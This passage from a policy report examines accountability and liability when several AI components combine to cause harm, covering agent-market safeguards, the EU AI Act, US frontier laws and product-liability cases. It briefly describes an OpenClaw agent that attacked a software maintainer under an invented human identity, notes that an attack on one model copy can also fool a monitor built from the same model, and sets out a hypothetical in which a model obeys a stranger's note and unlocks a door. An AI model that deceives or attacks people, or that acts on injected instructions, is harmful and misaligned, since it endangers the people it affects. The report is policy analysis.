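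- *Baseline agent safety* would require each agent to resist manipulation, stop on command and run in its own restricted space before it could join.
- *Monitoring and oversight* would look for sudden jumps in what groups can do, and for clusters of agents that work together unusually closely.
- *Regulation* would supply liability rules, safety standards, insurance and limits on how much power one group of agents can accumulate.

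One of the market rules would restrict combinations directly by letting agents that run code call agents that hold data only through a slow, monitored gateway. This resembles Brewer and Nash's wall, but it separates whole groups of agents regardless of what each agent has read.

The paper acknowledges that the layers reinforce one another only if they fail for different reasons. If four layers each miss one attack in ten and their failures are independent, one attack in 10,000 gets past all four, but if they all miss the same attacks, one in ten gets through. Many agents may be copies of the same model, which the paper counts as an advantage because it helps them coordinate. However, an attack that works on one copy is likely to work on the others, and on a monitor built from the same model.

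Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge other problems. The market is useful only if agents can affect the outside world, but every link to that world could allow harm. Human reviewers could not keep up with the volume of transactions. Safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so customers may prefer less careful ones. Whoever controls the central identity register and logs could abuse them. Many of the measures do not yet exist in a practical form.

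A more basic difficulty is that the proposal needs somebody to run the market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) distinguishes economies that people design from those that emerge spontaneously, and sealed economies from those open to the rest of the economy. By default, agents will simply take part in ordinary commerce, which is an open economy that emerges spontaneously and has no operator who can demand a deposit or halt trading. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes monitoring groups of agents, as well as single agents, for general abilities, to close the gap between checking each agent and assuring the whole system. This monitoring also requires an institution that can observe the agents' interactions.

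### Whether groups outperform single agents

A fair comparison between single agents and groups of agents must give both the same amount of computation, because extra attempts alone can improve results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of agent group across 180 configurations, using the same tools and a matched text budget.

The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, where agents can work on separate parts at once, a group with a central coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of group scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Coordination used up part of the budget, and errors could pass from one agent to the next.

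This partly supports the patchwork hypothesis. Groups can do much better on work that divides easily, including the kind of report in Tomašev and colleagues' example, but adding agents does not steadily produce general ability. The study also gave all agents the same tools, so it tested the division of labour but not the pooling of access.

Agents with different owners often have access to different things. If one agent has location records and another has names, together they can identify a person, even if neither is especially intelligent. A test of general ability would probably miss this added capability, because it comes from the agents' combined access rather than from the model itself.

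## Who is answerable for an assembled AI system

An organisation is answerable for a system if it has to explain the system's behaviour to somebody who can question the explanation and impose consequences. This is hard to arrange when several organisations supply the components, because each can truthfully say that it controlled only its own. Recent AI laws are meant to settle in advance who is answerable by requiring particular companies to look for dangers. But US state laws on advanced AI concentrate on the model, and the EU's main rules on assembled systems don't apply until December 2027.

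Suppose an employer in the EU hires a contractor to predict which staff are about to resign. The contractor connects four lawful components: a car park system that logs staff cars, the company's calendar software, a service that tracks changes to people's public professional profiles, and a language model. Anna has been leaving early every Thursday with nothing in her calendar, and she recently updated her profile. The model lists her as likely to resign, and her manager promotes somebody else. She was leaving early to visit her father in hospital. Every record about her was accurate, and none of the four suppliers sells a product that predicts resignations.

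### Many hands

In a 1980 article about public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of *many hands*. When many officials contribute to a policy, it is difficult to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. Thompson thought officials should answer individually for what they helped to cause, with allowance for what they knew and whether they had a choice. He rejected two common alternatives because blaming the most senior official ignores what the others did, and blaming the whole department lets each member avoid personal blame.

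Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, extended the idea to computers in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, lists the four levels at which she found it. No single person in a company makes every decision about its software. Separate teams write different parts and often borrow other people's code. The finished program depends on other programs. The hardware it runs on may also be at fault.

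Machine learning involves still more people. One group may choose the task, another train the model and a third monitor it after release, so a bias can enter at one stage and grow at the next. Other companies then build on the model for purposes its developer never considered. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless call tracing such harms "an addressable technical challenge". Anna has the more basic problem that she doesn't know the list exists, so she has no reason to ask anyone about it.

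Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue more pessimistically that under some arrangements no amount of effort can make anyone answerable. They reviewed 15 papers, analysed 27 interviews with AI professionals, and drew up 20 questions for diagnosing such cases, each checking for one warning sign. When they applied the questions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, they found 17 of the 20 signs. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it.

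That score is hard to interpret because they chose a striking case and did not try the questions on a system with a known operator. They also accept that changing an arrangement can restore accountability. If every agent had to identify its owner, as Tomašev and colleagues propose, the maintainer would have had somebody to complain to. The disagreement with Cooper and colleagues is therefore mostly about how much would have to change.

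### The accountability horizon

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term *accountability horizon* for the point in a supply chain beyond which an organisation cannot see what others do. A company normally knows the organisations it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones they deal with. The maker of the car park system knows the employer but may never have heard of the contractor. The model's developer sees an account in the contractor's name. The employer knows the contractor but might not know which model it uses.

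The participants can also vary from one run to the next. In one of Cobbe and colleagues' examples, software that detects a face in a video sends it to another company's recognition service, which may trigger an alert from a third company's system. If no face appears, neither of the other companies takes part. A list of suppliers made when the employer bought its system could be wrong by the time Anna complains.

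Cobbe and colleagues conclude that risk assessment is arguably the wrong tool for such chains, because an assessor needs to know both how a supplier made a component and how somebody will use it, and often nobody does. This goes a little too far, since the contractor can test the assembled system without knowing how the developer trained the model, for instance by comparing last year's predictions with who resigned. The contractor will have more trouble explaining a bad result that starts inside somebody else's component, or promising that the system will behave the same way after a supplier's next update.

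Anna sees less than anyone else. The EU's highest court has held that people have a right to know who received their personal data, but if the company that shared the data doesn't know who the recipients were, it need only give the types of recipient.

### Knowledge, power and duty

More information helps only when the problem is that nobody knows the whole system. Any of the four suppliers might have objected to the contractor's list, but none could have learned about it. Requiring the contractor to tell suppliers what it is building would give them the chance to object.

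Sometimes an organisation understands the danger but lacks the power to remove it. Anthropic found out about the surveillance platform in Mali, but closing the subscriber's account did not stop it. By then Anthropic had the information that disclosure is meant to provide, but it still needed a way to stop the system, or an authority that could.

An organisation can also have the power to prevent harm but no duty to use it. Flock already held the search logs, so giving it more information would not have changed much. Its position in Washington changed when the 2026 law made vendors responsible for preventing unauthorised sharing.

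### Evidence from AI supply chains

Companies that contribute to the same chatbot may each see little of the instructions it follows. The model's developer writes the first set, called a *system prompt*, and companies that build on the model can add their own. According to *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025), most of the companies that build on the model see only the instructions they wrote, and users usually see none.

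To find out whether such instructions affect how a model treats people, Neumann and colleagues gave six commercial models information about 50 demographic groups, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. All six models described the groups with more bias when the information was in the system prompt. In 40 scenarios about allocating resources, its placement could also change how a model ranked the groups. The study shows that a company could change how a model treats people by adding a line of text those people never see. It doesn't show how instructions from several companies interact, because the researchers wrote only one layer of instructions and could not see the developer's.

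A public map might let everyone see more of the industry, and Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) have started one in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. Their software searches Google for news about 36 developers of large models, month by month from November 2022, and a language model extracts business relationships from the results. By October 2026 they had more than 13,000 documents naming about 9,700 organisations. More than half of those organisations appear in fewer than three entries, so there is little evidence about them.

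As Cen and colleagues acknowledge, the map is most complete around the large developers and omits private deals. Anna's employer could use it to look up the model developer's cloud supplier, but the contractor's link between a car park and a calendar would probably be missing because such links aren't publicly announced. The map also records only relationships between companies, so it doesn't show what passes between their products, which is what a composed capability depends on.

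Even engineers who recognise a danger often think someone else should deal with it. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who work on AI at eight companies, at three universities and on six open-source projects. The participants consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always placed responsibility outside their own team.

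One person compared himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making equipment whose customer used it to make gun barrels. An engineer who built translation demonstrations said the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible. A technical lead whose company sold virtual reality services to the defence industry was relieved that programme managers dealt with the customers for him.

The study's sample is small, and all but one of the participants were men, so it can't show how common these attitudes are. But the attitudes aren't necessarily excuses, because somebody who writes a general-purpose library often can't know who will use it, and having to list every possible harm on a checklist won't give them that knowledge.

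Once a harm is discovered, different organisations may have to deal with different parts of it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes stopping a harm (recourse), correcting it (repair), compensating for it (reparation) and averting it (prevention). Anna's employer could take her off the list, but correcting the method would be the contractor's job, because the contractor decided that early departures are a sign of resignation.

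Hopkins and colleagues argue that an organisation's power within the chain affects which of these remedies people get. A large customer can press a model developer to fix a problem, while a small one usually has to accept the product as it is. They analyse roles and market structures, with an example from health care, but don't measure how often people obtain a remedy.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

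The strictest rules in the *AI Act*, the EU's main law on AI, apply to *high-risk* systems, which include those that evaluate workers' behaviour or influence promotions. Most duties fall on the system's "provider", meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it to use under their own name. The contractor would therefore be the provider of the resignation system, although it is the integrator in this report's terms.

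The contractor would have to test the system, document it, and deal with foreseeable risks from normal use and misuse. The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse expressly includes misuse that results from interaction with other systems, so the law does require somebody to examine this pipeline as a whole. The employer, as deployer, would have to monitor the system, keep its logs, and tell staff about it in advance. Anna could ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision about her.

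The contractor would assess its own compliance. For some biometric systems, an outside inspector called a *notified body* does this instead. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked with this year's changes, states that the inspector must be independent of the provider and of any other operator with an economic interest in the system.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer can acquire a provider's duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, lists three ways: selling another company's system under its own brand, modifying it substantially, or giving it a new, high-risk purpose. If Anna's employer bypassed the contractor and told an ordinary AI office assistant to rank staff by how likely they were to leave, the employer would become the provider. The same could happen if its IT department later connected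 sickness records to the contractor's finished product. A new connection can therefore give someone a duty to re-examine the system, but they can act on that duty only if they realise they have it.

The original provider is then no longer the provider of the modified system, but must supply information and reasonable technical access. It can avoid this obligation by stating clearly that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. A company that supplies tools, services or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and help it will give the provider. Free open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models.

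These rules partly address an objection that Cobbe and colleagues made to a draft of the Act. They warned that a company several steps downstream could become responsible for how somebody else had trained a model, while the model's developer had no duties. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give documentation to companies that build on them. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those with large-scale effects across the EU. The EU has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

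The duties for general-purpose models would neither make the developer examine the contractor's pipeline nor make the contractor responsible for the model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used in the original training. Connecting a model to a calendar involves no training, so it would generally not make a company the provider.

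The Act leaves a larger gap because it classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose. If the contractor built a similar system for a shopping centre, to predict which customers would stop coming, it would not be on the high-risk list, so the high-risk rules would not require anyone to examine the whole system. Data protection law would probably still require the shopping centre to assess the risks of monitoring people on that scale. The Act also puts no deployer duties on people who use AI for purely personal reasons, so somebody using I-XRAY out of curiosity might claim to be exempt.

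The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervision were running late. The change was published on 24 July and took effect three days later, less than a week before the original deadline, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems like the contractor's and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. By October the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards that companies are waiting for.

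### Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have put duties on the companies that develop the most advanced, or "frontier", models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act also requires a published framework but allows only 72 hours for the report. Both apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also requires annual independent audits from 2028.

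| Rules | Start date | Who has the main duties | Who must examine the resignation system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Provider of the assembled system | The contractor, or the employer if it becomes the provider |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Model developers | Nobody |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Large frontier developers | Nobody |
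| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Nobody |

The state laws don't cover a lost promotion, which is not a serious flaw. California's framework is about catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. But four lawful components could also contribute to a catastrophe, and the duties would still fall on the model's developer, who may not know about the other three components.

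SB 53 also excludes harm from a model in combination with other software if the model did not "materially contribute". This sensibly protects a developer whose model only corrected the spelling in an attacker's emails. The exclusion is harder to apply to a minimal unsafe set, in which every component is necessary, because somebody would have to decide when a necessary contribution is also material.

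### Making the deployer answer for everything

Most proposed rules assume that a single entity can be held to account, according to a review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss one another's work. The deployer, in Anna's case her employer, is an obvious candidate. She knows who it is. The employer chose to use the system on her, can stop using it today and can reconsider the promotion. It can also refuse to buy from suppliers that won't answer questions, which would give them a reason to be more open. Much existing regulation works this way. For example, a bank that uses AI still answers to its financial regulator for the result.

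This approach suits a large bank better than a small firm. Cobbe and colleagues point out that small customers typically get a take-it-or-leave-it contract and no access to the provider's systems. They also warn that a company with a duty it cannot meet may pretend to meet it, especially if regulators rarely check.

A deployer may also be the person others need protection from. A stalker who assembles something like I-XRAY will not carry out a risk assessment for the victim, and nobody could find the OpenClaw agent's operator. In such cases, holding only the deployer responsible leaves suppliers with no duty to prevent harm, although they may be the only ones a regulator can reach.

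### Dividing duties by contribution, knowledge and control

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) write in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a deployer may not know about a risk because suppliers keep information confidential, because the suppliers don't know about the risk themselves, or because it arises only when their technologies interact. In July 2026 the researchers proposed that each organisation's duties should depend on its contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its ability to prevent harm. The deployer would still be primarily responsible.

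Microsoft funded the research. The proposal would give suppliers like Microsoft more duties than they would have if the customer deploying the system were responsible for everything, but suppliers also benefit from leaving the customer primarily responsible.

In Anna's case, the employer would have to check the predictions before acting on them, and the contractor would have to test the assembled system. The model's developer might have to warn that the model is bad at predicting people's intentions, while the car park company would probably have few or no duties. Dividing the duties this way seems fairer than giving them all to the employer, but the criteria are hard to apply.

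Contribution is especially difficult to divide. If the prediction needs all four components, each supplier is equally necessary, but equal shares would make the car park company as responsible as the model's developer, which had far more influence on the result. A regulator would therefore have to rely mostly on knowledge and control, and both can create bad incentives. A developer that monitors its customers learns about more dangers than one that keeps no records, so it could be given more duties. A developer that releases its model for anyone to download gives up most of its control, and might claim that it no longer has any duties.

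A regulator could judge a company by what it ought to have known, rather than what it did know. That would discourage deliberate ignorance, but a company that can see only one or two steps down the chain could often say honestly that it had no way of knowing. Shared duties can also bring back the problem of many hands, because each organisation may expect another to act. If the deployer remains primarily responsible, Anna at least knows where to complain first.

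The EU adopted a rule of this kind in 2026 for AI that produces realistic sexual images of people without their consent. Since 2 December, a company may not market a system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes such images unless it has reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only if it uses AI to make such images. The safeguards required depend partly on how much control the company has over its system, so a company that runs its system through a website may have to follow up cases of misuse. Regulators must also consider whether a system is open source.

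Lawmakers could write this rule because they knew which output to forbid, and a developer can test its own image generator for that output. None of Anna's four suppliers could have run a similar test on its own product. The contractor could have run one, but the AI Act's high-risk rules do not require it to until December 2027.

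## Who is liable when a combination causes harm

Regulatory duties apply before harm occurs, while liability law determines who pays afterwards. The prospect of paying could give suppliers a reason to find out what customers build with their components. But in the US and the EU, the supplier of a sound component is usually not liable when someone else uses it in a dangerous product. Many surveillance harms also fall outside product liability.

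### The US component-parts rule

In September 1996 McArthur Davis was working on a line of metal presses at a microwave oven factory in Memphis. Each Komatsu press had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stopped the line if anything crossed it. But the factory's layout put a robot in the path of the last beam, so the line could run only with that light curtain switched off. Davis reached in to remove a piece of scrap, a colleague restarted the line from the main control panel, and the press crushed his hand.

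The danger came from combining the press and the robot. Davis's own expert witness said he was criticising the line, not the press. A federal court ruled for Komatsu, and an appeals court then asked the Tennessee Supreme Court whether state law protected the makers of sound components. The court answered that it did in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), and adopted section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, an influential summary of US law by a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Davis had already settled with Orii, the company that drew up the line's layout.

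Section 5 makes a supplier liable in two situations:

- The component is defective, and the defect causes the harm.
- The supplier "substantially participates" in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

The second situation can make a supplier liable even if its component is sound. According to the official comments, a supplier may participate substantially by designing a part specially for the product, helping to change the product so that the part fits, or playing a large role in deciding which part to use. Building a part to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice about it is not enough.

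Courts have justified the rule on the ground that suppliers would otherwise need an expert in every customer's line of business. That is a good reason to spare a model developer with thousands of customers, but it means US law deliberately excuses most suppliers from checking how customers use their products. The rule also makes it legally safer for a supplier to stay out of a customer's design than to help improve it. The exemption for technical advice reduces this problem but does not remove it.

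### The duty to warn in DeVries

Under the Restatement, a supplier generally has to warn only about its own component's risks, as Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn* explains. The U.S. Supreme Court made a limited exception in *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). Kenneth McAfee and John DeVries had served on navy ships whose pumps, blowers and turbines needed asbestos to work as intended. The manufacturers delivered much of the equipment without asbestos, which the Navy added later. Both men developed cancer, and their families sued the equipment manufacturers because the asbestos makers had gone bankrupt and the Navy was apparently immune.

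The lower court had held that a manufacturer could be liable if it could foresee the combination. The manufacturers argued that they owed no warning about parts that somebody else added. By six votes to three, the Supreme Court chose a position in between. A manufacturer must warn users if it meets three conditions:

1. Its product requires the other part.
2. It knows, or has reason to know, that the combined product is likely to be dangerous in its intended use.
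3. It has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger.

A product also "requires" a part if the manufacturer tells customers to add it, if the product is useless without it, or if the manufacturer supplied a similar part that it knew would need replacing.

The majority rejected foreseeability as a test because people can foreseeably combine most products with many others. Under that test, manufacturers would have to imagine all the combinations, and users would get too many warnings. Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, thought even the narrower rule went too far. He wrote that someone who buys a butcher's knife expects a warning about knives, but not about undercooked meat. He also argued that the maker of a dangerous product has less incentive to warn if other companies share the duty.

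The ruling covers only maritime law, and state courts disagree on the issue. New York and Maryland had already adopted similar rules, while California had rejected one. Even if every state followed *DeVries*, its first condition would exclude most of the pipelines in this report, because general-purpose components rarely require one another. For example, the glasses in I-XRAY work without a face search engine, and PimEyes works without a people-search site.

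### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app in which people talk to AI characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, became deeply attached to one of them and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google. The founders had developed language models at Google before they left in 2021. In August 2024, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed its model and rehired the founders.

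In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025) to proceed, including one against Google as a component maker. At this stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Garcia alleged that the app's underlying model was first built at Google, and that Google contributed intellectual property and the specialised computing the app depended on. The court held that these allegations, if proved, could make Google liable under both parts of the component rule. Character Technologies' use of technology similar to what Google had made public would not have been enough to make Google liable.

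The court also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted the app maker's wrongdoing. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Google's internal research on the dangers of its own models supported the claim that it knew, and the computing services it tailored to the app maker supported the claim that it helped substantially. The court contrasted these services with Twitter's, which ISIS had used on the same terms as everyone else.

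Software makers often argue that product liability doesn't apply to them because they sell a service. The court treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in the conversations. This distinction could protect a data broker, because US courts generally don't treat information as a product.

Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Google denied making or running the app or any of its components. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling is only a trial court's view of allegations that were never proven. The companies' relationship was also unusual, since the app's technology came out of Google and partly returned there, as *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* recounts on Eric Goldman's blog. A developer that sells the same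 API access to everyone is in a position more like Twitter's.

### When the integrator cannot pay

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, which it blamed on high development costs (Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it wanted to sell nearly everything it owned "free and clear" of claims. In such a sale, the buyer generally takes the assets without the old debts, and people with claims against the seller must seek a share of the proceeds. Disney made an opening bid of $20 million for some of the assets. The auction was scheduled for 1 December and the court hearing on the sale for 3 and 4 December.

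Suppose another family now won $10 million from the company for a similar death, but the company paid such creditors only 20 cents on the dollar. The family would get $2 million. If the court also held a solvent supplier liable for the full amount, the family could collect the other $8 million from it. But many US states limit each defendant's liability to its own share of the blame, so a supplier that was 10% responsible might owe only $1 million.

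The same problem lay behind *DeVries*. Gorsuch suspected that the majority ruled against the equipment makers partly because they might be "among the only solvent potential defendants left", and he objected that liability should follow responsibility instead of serving as social insurance. His objection is reasonable for a pump maker that followed the law of its day, but weaker for a supplier that helped design the product and profited from it.

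### The EU's new directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. An injured person must prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless.

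Software, including AI systems, is a product under the directive, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Free open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. Information, such as a list of home addresses, is not a product. But a digital service counts as a component if a product needs it to perform one of its functions and the product's manufacturer controls the connection. The directive's example of such a *related service* is the traffic data in a navigation system. A data broker's live feed might qualify, but a one-off sale of records would not.

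A manufacturer controls a connection if it makes the connection itself or agrees to someone else making it. Making the connection technically possible or failing to forbid it does not alone count as agreement. A company that approves outside apps one by one, as Meta does for its glasses, could therefore be liable for more of them than a company that lets anyone connect.

Article 7 lists factors for courts to consider when they decide whether a product is defective. One is the reasonably foreseeable effect that other products could have on it if people can be expected to use them together, including through a connection. This goes further than *DeVries* because the product doesn't have to require the other one. However, it is only one factor, and it concerns other products' effects on this one, so it does not clearly cover a face search engine that works normally and passes its results to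 something harmful.

If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the injured person can claim from the makers of both. They are jointly liable, so either may have to pay the full amount and then try to recover some from the other. The component's maker is not liable if it proves that the defect resulted from the product's design or from instructions the product's manufacturer gave it. As in the US, the supplier of a sound component is normally not liable.

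The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Privacy violations, discrimination and purely financial losses are not grounds for a claim by themselves. Anna could not use the directive to claim for her lost promotion, nor could a passer-by use it to claim just for being identified by I-XRAY. It would cover a medically recognised illness in a stalker's victim, but the victim would have to show that a defective product caused the illness. Other laws, including data protection law, may provide compensation where the directive doesn't.

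### A lock that opens for a stranger

In a hypothetical case, a start-up sells a system that lets in visitors while the owner is busy. It combines a doorbell camera that can read text, a language model and an electronic lock, each from a different company. An engineer from the lock company helped the start-up redesign the system so the model could open the door without a PIN. The model's developer provided its standard API and a warning that the model may follow instructions from strangers.

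A man holds up a note to the camera saying that the owner, Marta, has approved his visit. The camera reads the note correctly, the model sends the command to unlock, and the lock obeys. He comes in and injures her. Assuming that an American court accepts the system as a product, the likely results are these:

| Company | US component-parts rule | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Liable for the defective system | Liable for the defective system |
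| Camera maker | Not liable | Not liable |
| Lock maker | Liable if the engineer's help was substantial participation | Liable only if the lock itself was defective |
| Model developer | Liable only if the model was defective | Liable only if the model was defective |

The engineer's work matters much more in the US, where a supplier that helps modify a product can be liable even if the part it supplied was not defective. In the EU, Marta would have to argue that the lock was defective because its maker should have expected people to connect it to AI models and should have required a PIN. The lock maker could answer that the start-up's design was to blame.

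The case against the model's developer is harder to predict. Marta could argue that a model that obeys a stranger's note is defective. The developer could reply that this weakness is well known and that the start-up should not have given such a model control of a door. The developer's warning would help its defence, but under the directive a warning alone cannot make a defective product safe.

*DeVries* would probably not help Marta, because neither the lock nor the model requires the other. In the EU, the intruder's crime would not reduce the liability of any company whose product was defective.

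If Marta's damages were €200,000 and the start-up had only €20,000 left, she could recover the full amount in the EU only if the lock or the model was also defective. If the intruder had only tricked the system into telling him when she was at home, the directive would give her no claim.

### Whether liability would make suppliers look downstream

Liability could make suppliers more careful with customers whose products they help design, at least if a failure could injure someone. The lock company, for instance, might refuse to remove the PIN. Liability is much less likely to make a supplier examine customers it barely knows.

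Marta knows that her door opened, but the evidence that would explain why is spread across several companies' logs. The directive requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. If the case is still too complex to prove, the court must presume the defect or its link to the harm, provided that Marta shows it is likely. But only a defendant has to disclose evidence, so Marta must work out whom to sue before she can see any of it, and people who never learn that a pipeline profiled them have no reason to sue.

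Contracts can also shift the cost from a supplier to its customer. Under the directive, a supplier cannot use its terms to limit what it owes an injured person, but it may still be able to make its customer promise to repay whatever it loses in court. A customer that is a small start-up may have to accept. The supplier then has less reason to investigate the start-up's product, but more reason to check that the start-up is insured, because a bankrupt start-up could not repay it. The directive lets EU countries set up funds for people who cannot collect from an insolvent company, but doesn't require them to.

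Deliberate misuse is the hardest case. A stalker who assembles something like I-XRAY for private use doesn't sell it, so the directive's rules for manufacturers don't apply to him, although other laws do. His suppliers would mostly have sold him components that weren't defective. In the US, they would be liable for aiding him only if they actually knew what he was doing and gave him substantial help. Ignoring suspicious signs would not count as knowledge. This gives suppliers a reason not to investigate, as does *Garcia*, in which Google's own safety research became evidence against it.

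Making suppliers liable regardless of what they knew would remove that advantage. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, proposes similar criminal offences that would hold AI developers responsible for public harm and systemic risks without proof of intent. One of his concerns is an AI agent that hires people for small jobs without telling them that the jobs add up to a crime. This kind of liability would be easier to defend for the agent's developer, who can test and restrict it, than for the suppliers of all the tools it uses. If the rule covered every supplier, each would have to predict what all the others' products might do with its own, which is the problem the Supreme Court saw in *DeVries*.

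## Detecting misuse that is spread across organisations

A victim can sue only after somebody discovers the misuse, and each organisation involved may see nothing unusual. Banks, online platforms and AI developers therefore warn one another about suspicious customers and methods. These warnings can expose such misuse, but they can also spread one organisation's mistake to all the others.

### Why joined records reveal more

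Suppose a man pays €3,000 in cash into each of five banks on the same day. Each bank sees a deposit of roughly what a market trader might take in a week. Only someone who could see all five accounts would learn that he had split up €15,000. According to Pinsent Masons, the Dutch government argued on these grounds that banks should be allowed to monitor transactions together, since criminals often spread money across several banks to avoid notice. Similarly, the dating-app network divided its work among three AI models, so each model's provider saw only part of it.

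Organisations may also hold weak warning signs that become more useful together. Suppose one customer in 100,000 misuses a service, and a certain sign is 50 times likelier among misusers than among other customers. Seeing that sign multiplies the odds that a customer is a misuser by 50, which raises the probability from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 2,000. A second, independent sign of the same strength, seen by another organisation, raises it to about 1 in 41.

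Now imagine ten million customers, of whom 100 are misusers, and let each sign appear in half of the misusers and 1% of everyone else:

| Signs required | Misusers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a misuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50 | About 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Two | 25 | About 1,000 | 1 in 41 |
| Three | 12 or 13 | About 10 | 56% |

Investigators could look into the thousand or so people who show two signs of misuse, but probably not the 100,000 who show one. About 40 of every 41 people on the shorter list are still innocent, and the list misses half of the misusers whom a single sign would have flagged.

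The calculation also assumes that the signs are independent. If two companies both treat VPN use as suspicious, both will flag a journalist who always uses a VPN. The second flag adds almost no evidence, and the chance that she is a misuser stays near 1 in 2,000.

Sharing information can create false agreement. Suppose one bank reports a customer to a second bank, and the second bank marks him as suspicious because of that report. If the first bank takes the mark as confirmation, it counts its own evidence twice.

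### Four schemes compared

Three of these schemes are for banks, and the fourth is for companies trying to stop the sexual exploitation of children online. Transaction Monitoring Netherlands has closed, but the other three are still running.

| Scheme | What members share | Who may see it | What triggers sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 314(b), US | Information about possible money laundering, terrorist financing or fraud | Participating financial institutions | An institution's own suspicion |
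| COSMIC, Singapore | Information about particular customers | Six major banks and the regulator | Several "red flags" that meet a set threshold |
| Transaction Monitoring Netherlands | Transaction data | A joint venture of five banks | None, because the banks monitored transactions jointly |
| Lantern | Web addresses, file fingerprints, keywords and account details | Enrolled companies | Signs of child sexual exploitation |

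Section 314(b) and COSMIC work only if a bank already suspects someone. Neither would expose the man with five deposits unless at least one bank thought his €3,000 deposit was odd. Joint monitoring could find him, but only by examining the payments of many people whom no bank suspected. It is therefore the best of the three bank schemes for detecting misuse that looks ordinary to each bank, and the hardest to reconcile with privacy.

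### How the bank schemes have worked

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects financial institutions from liability when they share information to identify possible money laundering or terrorist activity, according to *Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)* by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes office. Institutions can share security camera footage, IP addresses, and patterns such as a newly added payee followed by a large transfer (Willkie (2026)). In June 2026 FinCEN issued new guidance on fraud, which Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* describes as a significant broadening of the scheme.

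Sharing remains voluntary, and few institutions take part. Sphinx's *FinCEN 314(b) Information Sharing*, a software vendor's guide, puts participation at roughly 6,100 of the more than 324,000 businesses that file reports under US anti-money-laundering law, or about 2%. A criminal can still prevent two banks from combining their information about him by using one that participates and one that doesn't.

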